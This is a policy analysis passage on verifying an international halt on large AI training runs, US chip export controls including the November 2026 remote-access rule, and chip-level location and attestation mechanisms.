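Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "compute pause button", a set of controls that governments could build in advance and use to stop training runs above an agreed size. The plan includes limits built into the chips, but much of it is record-keeping. Chipmakers would report production and sales to an international registry. A separate chain-of-custody database would follow each chip by a unique identifier, recording its owner, location and declared use. Cloud companies would run know-your-customer checks on anyone renting large amounts of computing power.

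Inspectors can detect missing chips by comparing separate records. If factories report making a million chips and owners declare only 900,000, inspectors know that 100,000 are missing, though not where they are. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that inspectors check the registry against factory logs, customs papers and large buyers' purchase records, and use surprise audits to catch false entries.

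Both proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. It has also uncovered undeclared work, including Iranian enrichment facilities in the early 2000s. Its record shows that countries will accept intrusive inspection of a valuable technology. But undeclared chips would be harder to detect in one respect, because they leave no residue like the traces of nuclear material that inspectors can find in environmental samples. Detection also did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a nuclear weapon.

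A registry that starts at the factory also misses every chip sold before it began. Scher and colleagues argue that these older chips will still matter even as new production shrinks their share of the total, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Their plan for existing chips starts with the biggest clusters, which are the quickest to misuse and the easiest to find. The table combines their timetable with the outward signs of each size of facility, taken mostly from Koopmanschap and Barten. The training times use the assumptions that favour someone cheating on the halt.

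| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Power lines visible to satellites |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers; about 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital; about 1 MW |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container; about 0.1 MW |
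| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None that sets it apart |

Most AI chips are in a small number of large facilities, so the proposal projects that authorities could register most of the chips within days, though registering most of the clusters would take far longer. Domestic authorities would require owners to declare their hardware, check sales records, interview data-centre technicians and offer to buy chips. Foreign inspectors would make spot checks and watch for sites using unusual amounts of power. They might also visit aluminium smelters to check that none had been converted into data centres.

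The treaty text gives parties 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the timetable in the appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. For much of that time, a party could be in breach without deliberately hiding anything.

### Where enforcement breaks first

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, ask how small a violation can be before inspectors can no longer prevent it. They divide verification into three sub-problems. Inspectors must stop the owners of monitored chips from misusing them ("escape from the control regime"), make sure new chips go to monitored sites ("uncontrolled resource acquisition"), and find undeclared existing chips ("hidden capacity").

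They then compare eight proposals, including the draft agreement, the pause button and the Oxford report, and count 15 kinds of measure against escape, 11 against uncontrolled acquisition and 8 for finding hidden capacity. These totals depend on how they group similar ideas. They find no measure for detecting hidden capacity in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, or in the pause button plan, which Koopmanschap helped to write and which mentions satellite and energy monitoring only in passing. Only Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities. Four of the eight set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

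For each measure, Koopmanschap and Barten look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold, or equivalent facility size, at which it stops working. They expect control of both new and monitored chips to last. Each new chip can carry a record from the factory onwards, and a covert factory for advanced chips is not currently feasible. Inspectors watch each monitored chip individually and can insist on a shutdown if all else fails. They expect detection of hidden capacity to fail first, because inspectors can only suspect that a hidden facility exists, and smaller facilities leave weaker signs.

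According to one analysis, satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size needs heavy cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. Housing 10,000 H100s takes only about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A facility with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

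The 10 MW figure comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. This is good evidence that large sites are detectable, but four misses can't establish the smallest site a determined intelligence agency could find.

Electricity records are of limited use for finding hidden data centres. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. A government could also keep a facility out of the records by generating its power on site. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, but only from nearby, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search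 a whole country.

Paper trails can identify the owners of many chips that satellites cannot locate. Epoch AI could place only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips in a particular facility, but it traced all but 4.5 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of those 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of this remainder as well, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a loose upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, since even a facility with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal.

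Under the draft agreement, inspectors would therefore have to find clusters about 600 times smaller than those that satellites reliably detect. To find the clusters that satellites miss, they would depend on sales records, informers and defectors. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers and supply-chain records as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size down to 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful, because a small facility employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents.

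The threat from a hidden cluster depends on what its owner could train. At the speeds in the table, a training run on 1,000 hidden chips would exceed the ceiling in 12 days, but Scher and colleagues set that ceiling below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York law. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about four months, and one of 100,000 about 12 days. With current training methods, the more serious threat is a large facility that a government has worked to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

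Their confidence about monitored chips also needs qualifying, because they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A host government can expel inspectors and restart the machines, and in a declared facility with 100,000 chips it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in an afternoon. Gathering chips in known places makes them easier for others to disable, but they would have little time to decide whether to do so.

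### Checking what the known chips have done

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still have to establish what the owner is doing with them. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and Harack and colleagues build on it. A developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the training data, the settings and copies of the weights at intermediate stages. An inspector can then start from one copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next copy. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector would normally test only parts of it.

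Two technical details make this check harder. The same calculation on the same type of chip can give slightly different results, so the inspector has to distinguish this noise from a false record. A developer could also start from a partly trained model and declare it as new, which would hide the earlier computation. To prevent that, the random numbers that set the initial weights must come from a source the inspector can check.

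Even a perfect transcript covers only the run the developer declares. It can't reveal a second run on chips the inspector doesn't know about, so Shavit's method works only alongside chip tracking.

Inspection also exposes secrets. The data and code behind a frontier model are valuable to competitors and, if the model is for military use, to enemies. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides jointly build and guard a data centre, preferably in a neutral country, to run the checks. The developer's computers would first produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the data. The string reveals nothing about the data but lets the developer prove later that the data hasn't been changed. The developer would then send the data to the shared data centre, where a program that both sides had inspected would test it and release only the result.

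The commitments could come from security features already present in some AI chips, or from new devices attached to the network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop and install these devices much faster than new chips, perhaps after several months of focused work. But the neutral data centre faces security problems with no publicly known solution, and they say the whole field depends heavily on whether such a data centre is feasible.

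They judge that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. This estimate allows for rapid progress in algorithms, training spread over many small sites, and military users who insist on secrecy. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now.

The two judgements are less opposed than they look, and Scher is an author of both documents. Harack and colleagues want inspectors to catch forbidden work while permitted work carries on at full speed and in private. They mention powering chips down but set that option aside as too damaging to a country's AI industry. The draft agreement makes powering down the fallback whenever verification falls short. So governments could check a halt at known sites today if they were willing to switch off whatever they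 couldn't verify. The five years of research would allow a halt that leaves more of the AI economy running.

### Fewer chips, more inspectors

The 16-chip limit assumes that training methods stay roughly as they are. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower the limit at the same rate to keep the same level of security. After three years it would be

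16 ÷ 3³ = 16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 H100-equivalents,

which is less than one chip. Before long, governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

Their agreement therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Parties would ban work on substantially better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored facilities, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

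Monitoring AI research is harder than tracking chips because research isn't a physical object. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work, so it may be feasible to track those few hundred. But they acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Inspectors could verify a halt in large-scale training quite well and still miss a discovery that made such training unnecessary.

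Existing models raise a similar problem. The agreement lets people keep running them, on the assumption that they can't do much to bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues made that judgement in August 2025, and models have become far more capable since. If existing models can do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors have to examine what chips are used for during inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult that would be, and warn that it might become impossible.

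None of this can begin unless governments want it. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume that the political will exists, and Harack and colleagues expect AI computation to remain largely unverifiable without it. Scher and colleagues say the will might grow in steps, as it has in nuclear arms control. They sketch a sequence in which the United States and China first issue joint declarations, begin tracking chips and fund research on verification. In the second stage, the two governments would open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test the inspection methods on each other. The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would take effect only in the fourth stage.

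## Export controls and cloud customer checks as denial to rivals

Under the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted, China would keep its chips, could go on buying new ones, and would let American inspectors see them all. Advocates of the national-lead program instead want China to have as few advanced chips as possible, and they need records of buyers and renters mainly to keep chips away from Chinese developers. The United States has pursued this policy since 2022, so there is some evidence of how well it works.

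### How a chip shortage is supposed to buy safety

The argument for denial depends on the claim that a shortage of compute limits what a rival can build. Amodei defended this claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's low training costs had led many people to doubt that frontier AI needed so many chips.

Amodei replied that companies spend their savings on better models. Suppose $10 million of training produces a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks. A technique that halves the cost would let a developer build the same model for $5 million, but developers keep spending $10 million or more and get a better one. Competitors soon adopt the technique too, so the company with more chips stays ahead.

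His figures also allow a rough estimate of how far ahead. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. If a rival has 1/R of the leader's compute, and both learn the same methods at the same time, the rival can afford any given model later than the leader by

t = ln R ÷ ln 4 years.

A threefold disadvantage means a delay of about nine and a half months, and a tenfold disadvantage means one of about 20 months. Either delay would be shorter if the rival's stock of chips grew in the meantime.

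On these numbers, denial delays rivals by months, or at best a couple of years. Amodei thought this delay could be decisive. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, it and the United States would both have such systems, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. They might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better ones.

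The argument also depends on the United States and its allies controlling the supply, which they can only do together because ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. In his June 2026 essay calling for a coalition of democracies, Amodei therefore asks allies to tighten and coordinate their controls on chips and chipmaking machines. He would like the coalition to admit any country that meets its standards, and ideally to include the whole world.

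The last premise is that a lead makes AI safer, and Amodei's case for it has changed over time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed protecting democracy through an "entente" of democracies that would block or delay adversaries' access to chips, gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. In the DeepSeek essay, he wrote that the goal was to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, and did not mention time for safety research. He made that connection in the ChinaTalk interview and again in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he argued that withholding chips would slow autocracies by a few years and give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Quartz quoted him as writing that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist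 Party.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for chip controls on different grounds in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They doubt that any country could race to AI dominance undisturbed, because rivals would sabotage its data centres before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and hope it will deter reckless projects. They want to deny AI chips chiefly to terrorists and rogue states, and they want governments to track the chips much as they track fissile material. They also want the United States to stay competitive and to make more chips at home, because it depends heavily on Taiwan. But a reader could accept their whole case for chip security and still reject an American bid for a decisive lead over China.

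In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to build human-level AI, disputes the last premise. He argues that the entente strategy would harm American national security regardless of one's views on ethics or geopolitics, because if nobody knows how to control human-level AI, the country that builds it first gains nothing from the lead.

Amodei can answer that the buffer is meant to solve that problem. But export controls apply to foreign buyers and don't require American developers to slow down or do more safety work. Whether developers use the buffer for safety depends on other laws and their own restraint.

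### From the first ban to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, take its speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic,

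989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its score at 8 bits is the same.

The October 2022 rules applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the test of connection speed, which brought those chips under the rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* dates the change to 17 November 2023 and describes it as part of a package to close loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip slow enough to remain legal.

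DeepSeek's hardware shows the effect of these revisions. Amodei cites reports that in early 2025 the company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Any H100s must have been smuggled, because BIS had banned their export to China from the start. The H800s had probably arrived before October 2023, and the H20s were still legal. Amodei takes this mix as a sign that the controls were working, since without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. The mix is equally a sign of how long each gap in the controls stayed open.

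Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere, such as to a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, extended licensing to the whole world, with few limits for close allies and caps for most other countries. It also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models.

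The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this framework. Some exporters apparently concluded that the older requirement had also lapsed. On 31 May 2026 BIS told them that the requirement still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains, and pointed them to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

Meanwhile the administration had loosened the controls on sales to China itself. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced chips there under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing speed and more memory, qualifies,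 but its successor, the B200, is over the limit at about 36,000 TPP. At the same time, the United States raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

An exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers. An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

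Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. This ceiling is generous if the purpose is denial. If American customers had bought a million units of a chip, China could receive 500,000, ten times the number of chips DeepSeek reportedly had. BIS justifies the limits as a way to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States, a weaker aim than keeping China far behind.

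### Renting what one may not buy

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could often rent chips that they could not buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The customer received results rather than hardware or controlled software. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy H100s and rent them to a company in Beijing, although shipping the same chips there required a licence.

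In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned them, collecting names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to make foreign resellers of their services run similar checks. The rules would have required providers to tell the government when a foreign customer's work could train a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity.

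The proposal was meant to inform the government and did not forbid renting computing power to Chinese developers. It also did not cover foreign companies that owned their data centres and did not resell American providers' services. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's provisions on AI training.

Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that such checks could be part of a wider role for cloud providers, as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks are in combating money laundering. Providers would secure the models and data on their machines, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report, and cut off any who break the rules.

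Cloud providers can use their existing billing records to identify a customer that might be training a frontier model. They cannot tell from those records what the model is for, and inspecting the customer's data and code to find out would breach the confidentiality that customers pay for.

For denial, what matters most is the customer's nationality, and the rule that BIS adopted in November 2026 is built around that.

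### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on physical shipments. BIS wrote in the rule that it would make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

BIS restricts remote access to computing power by attaching a condition to advanced AI chips, rather than by declaring that renting out compute is an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers these chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute (more than 12,000,000 TPP in total) to certain companies.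 These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China.

In H100s, this comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The limit counts performance, so it allows fewer chips of a faster type.

| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches 12,000,000 TPP | Case-by-case review for sale to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | About 5,070 | Yes |
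| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | About 570 | Yes, just below the limit |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 330 | No |

At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days, and one of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated size of DeepSeek's R1, in about five months. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take just over a year, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. A Chinese company renting just under the limit could still train a model of R1's size, but the rule blocks the much larger rentals that a frontier run needs.

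BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning facilities on a network that share resources and balance work as one system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two of its own buildings. It is less clear what happens if a developer rents 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, because each operator would be below the limit but the developer would have 7,500 chips. The developer could use them to run models for customers or for separate experiments, and better methods of training across sites would make them useful for a single large run.

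Published summaries also differ on whose use counts toward the limit. Morrison Foerster describes the total as compute provided to covered companies, in the plural, while Wiley describes it as compute provided to one such company. An operator with ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would be over the limit on the first reading and well under it on the second. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how capacity is added up to be key issues in the public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

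The duty depends on what the parties know. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it if a company has deliberately avoided finding out. A seller therefore has to ask the data centre who its customers will be, and the data centre has to ask its customers who owns them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must all look for direct and indirect ownership by companies or people in the listed countries. A Singapore address and a Singaporean director are not enough to clear a customer whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

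In most cases the provider doesn't have to find out what the customer is computing. The limit applies to running finished models as well as training them, even though BIS describes the aim as preventing training. But the limit exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shops or posts for social media users. A provider that relies on this exemption has to establish that the customer is running a recommender rather than using the same chips to train a language model.

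The rule also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve a local bank and then rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, it needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threatens their ability to buy more American chips, which matters much more to a company planning to expand than to one content with the chips it has.

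The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. In response, Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls and was consulting the businesses affected.

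The same document formally abolished most of the diffusion framework. The United States has thus replaced a plan to ration chips across most of the world with controls based mainly on the identity of the customer's parent company. These controls require less of allies, but they make denial depend on ownership records, which are easier to falsify than the location of a data centre.

### Evidence that denial has worked

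Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in a worldwide dataset of AI clusters in March 2025, and China about 15%. This fivefold ratio is approximate because the dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI compute and Chinese owners have reason to be secretive.

Chinese factories have not closed this gap. In January 2025 Amodei described Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best, as substantially less capable than Nvidia's. He added that no significant cluster of them existed outside China, which suggested that Huawei was struggling to meet demand at home. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, well short of the millions Amodei thought a country would need.

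The gap in models is smaller. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. With a fivefold shortage of compute, the simple formula above predicts

ln 5 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.16 years,

or about 14 months. A national total is only a rough guide to what one developer can use, so the mismatch proves little by itself. But a shorter lag is what one would expect if Chinese developers were also renting chips abroad, buying smuggled ones, training on the outputs of American models, or learning from published research. The first two are failures of the controls that better enforcement could correct. Chip controls can do nothing about the other two.

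It is also hard to tell how much of the lag the controls caused, because Chinese companies were behind before October 2022 and had less money to spend. R1, which both sides of the debate cite, is a poor test. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as a major American developer, and concluded that its hardware shortage was not much worse than its rivals'. He judged its previous model, V3, to be about as good as American models seven to ten months older. A shortage of compute would show more clearly as the leaders moved to clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, and in early 2025 he expected the gap to widen for that reason.

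Estimates of chip smuggling vary enormously. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Scher and colleagues' range for the total, 100,000 to a million H100s, is similarly wide. Grunewald and Fist's median is nearly three times DeepSeek's reported fleet and, in number of chips, close to Huawei's maximum output for 2025.

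Amodei argued that smuggling has a natural limit because smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but hardly ten billion. The case of Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington for its Chinese ties, casts doubt on that claim. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed agreed to buy $12 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips and that some of them may have ended up in China. The Information, which covered the new rule in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, has put Nvidia chip sales to China through this connection at more than $7 billion. These claims come from press reports, not court findings. The trade did come to light, as Amodei predicted for trade of this size, but apparently only after buyers had received a great many chips.

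### Withholding chips or selling them

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead think withholding chips is the wrong way to do it. Nvidia and officials in the Trump administration make this case. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

Critics of the controls argue that developers write their software for the chips they have. Developers with Nvidia chips use its programming tools, and would have to rewrite and retest much of their work to switch suppliers later. They add that sales to China fund Nvidia's research and deprive Huawei of revenue it could use to improve its own chips. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four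 years. On this view, denying China chips gives the United States a few years' advantage but leaves it facing a strong Chinese chip industry that it cannot influence.

Supporters of denial reply that Huawei is limited by how many chips it can make. If it already sells every AI chip it produces, an imported H200 adds to China's total rather than displacing a Huawei chip. They also point out that Beijing has funded a domestic chip industry for years and would be unlikely to stop because Nvidia was willing to sell. China's dependence on American chips also gives the United States less leverage than it seems to, because chips already delivered keep working after a ban.

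Amodei rejects the commercial framing. He argues that exporting one's "technology stack" makes sense for the internet or telecommunications, but that AI resembles nuclear weapons in its effect on the balance of power. This argument is persuasive only to people who already expect AI to become that powerful soon, since anyone who expects it to develop more like the internet has good reason to care about market share.

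The H200 policy could have tested the two theories, but very few of the chips have been sold so far. The administration granted licences in May 2026, and Nvidia has acknowledged that they attracted little interest. H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Sales this small cannot make Chinese developers dependent, and they add little to China's computing power. While Huawei's output remains small, supporters of denial have the stronger argument about the next few years. The longer-term claim, that denial speeds up the growth of a Chinese rival to Nvidia, is harder to dismiss, because its supporters never expected the effect this early.

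Congress has been more inclined than the president to withhold chips. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced a bill with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and others that would press allies to stop selling chip-making equipment to manufacturers in adversarial countries. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's companies. The bill would affect ASML's older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government objects on the company's behalf. If the bill became law, a lead built on allied factories would rest partly on American threats to allies, whereas Amodei describes a voluntary coalition.

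Amodei supports the OVERWATCH bill, which would let Congress block individual sales of AI chips to adversaries, much as it can block arms sales. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over the remote use of controlled chips. BIS could then regulate chip rentals directly, whereas the November rule can only restrict the supply of chips to the company renting them out.

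In September, Senate Republicans agreed to put the Ricketts bill into the annual defence bill, together with one from Senator Tom Cotton that would require chips to report their location. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google lobbied against both, arguing that even the impression of tighter government control would make foreign customers distrust American products. Negotiators could still drop both measures, as they had a year earlier with one that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. In early December 2026 the stricter controls were still pending, and The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before acting.

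## Controls built into the chips

Senator Cotton's measure in the defence bill is the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters show that AI chips sold abroad are still where they should be. It is closer to becoming American law than any other proposal for hardware-enabled mechanisms. Researchers have suggested much more ambitious ones, including chips that count their own computations, chips that can exchange data quickly only with others in a fixed group, and chips that slow down when a licence expires.

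*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers building such mechanisms into network cards and switches as well as AI chips. The report came out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security engineers, machine-learning researchers and policy specialists. Some mechanisms need a new chip design, but others need only new firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, because recent chips already have suitable security features.

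### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists adding a satellite-positioning receiver to each chip as one option. A cheat can feed the receiver false signals, however, and Ansari considers timing harder to fake. In a timing check, a trusted "landmark" server in a known position sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its own secret key and returns. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

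Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds is at most

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

from the server. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and every router on the way adds delay.

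Suppose an exporter has permission to ship chips to Singapore, and the authorities worry that the chips will end up in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal sent over fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel from a server in Singapore to Shenzhen and back. A chip that replies in 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of the server, which rules out China but not Malaysia or parts of Indonesia. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does through fibre, so someone cheating with a radio link could place the chip up to 750 km away, still far short of China. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

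Someone cheating can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out that interference therefore widens the area where the chip might be and doesn't produce a convincing false location. The weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who extracted it could have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

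Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, that margin corresponds to about a third of a millisecond. Checks this accurate can usually distinguish one country from another, but they can't show that a chip has moved to a warehouse across town.

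The method is also cheap. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, costing under $1 million in total over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have already demonstrated the technique on Nvidia H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track the AI chips in its own data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

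### Reporting what a chip has computed

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether a developer in Beijing is renting it or what that developer is training. To learn those things, an outsider needs evidence about the work the chip is doing.

With attestation, a chip issues a signed report about the software it is running. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory. At startup, the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature and then signs a report of its own state. A trusted execution environment on the server's main processor verifies the report. This protected area shields code and data even from the machine's owner. Chipmakers developed these features for cloud customers who don't want their provider to read their data.

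In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed using the same features for governance. A developer would make a claim about a training run, such as how much computation it took or which dataset it used. A regulator could then use the trusted execution environment to confirm that the evidence for the claim was genuine, without seeing the data. They paired this verification with operating licences, which would let a government act against, for example, an owner who had acquired chips in breach of export controls.

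Existing attestation falls well short of this. According to Ansari, current versions on AI chips don't support work that runs across several GPUs, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia has said it will add broader support in a later generation. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from SGX, Intel's older version for ordinary processors.

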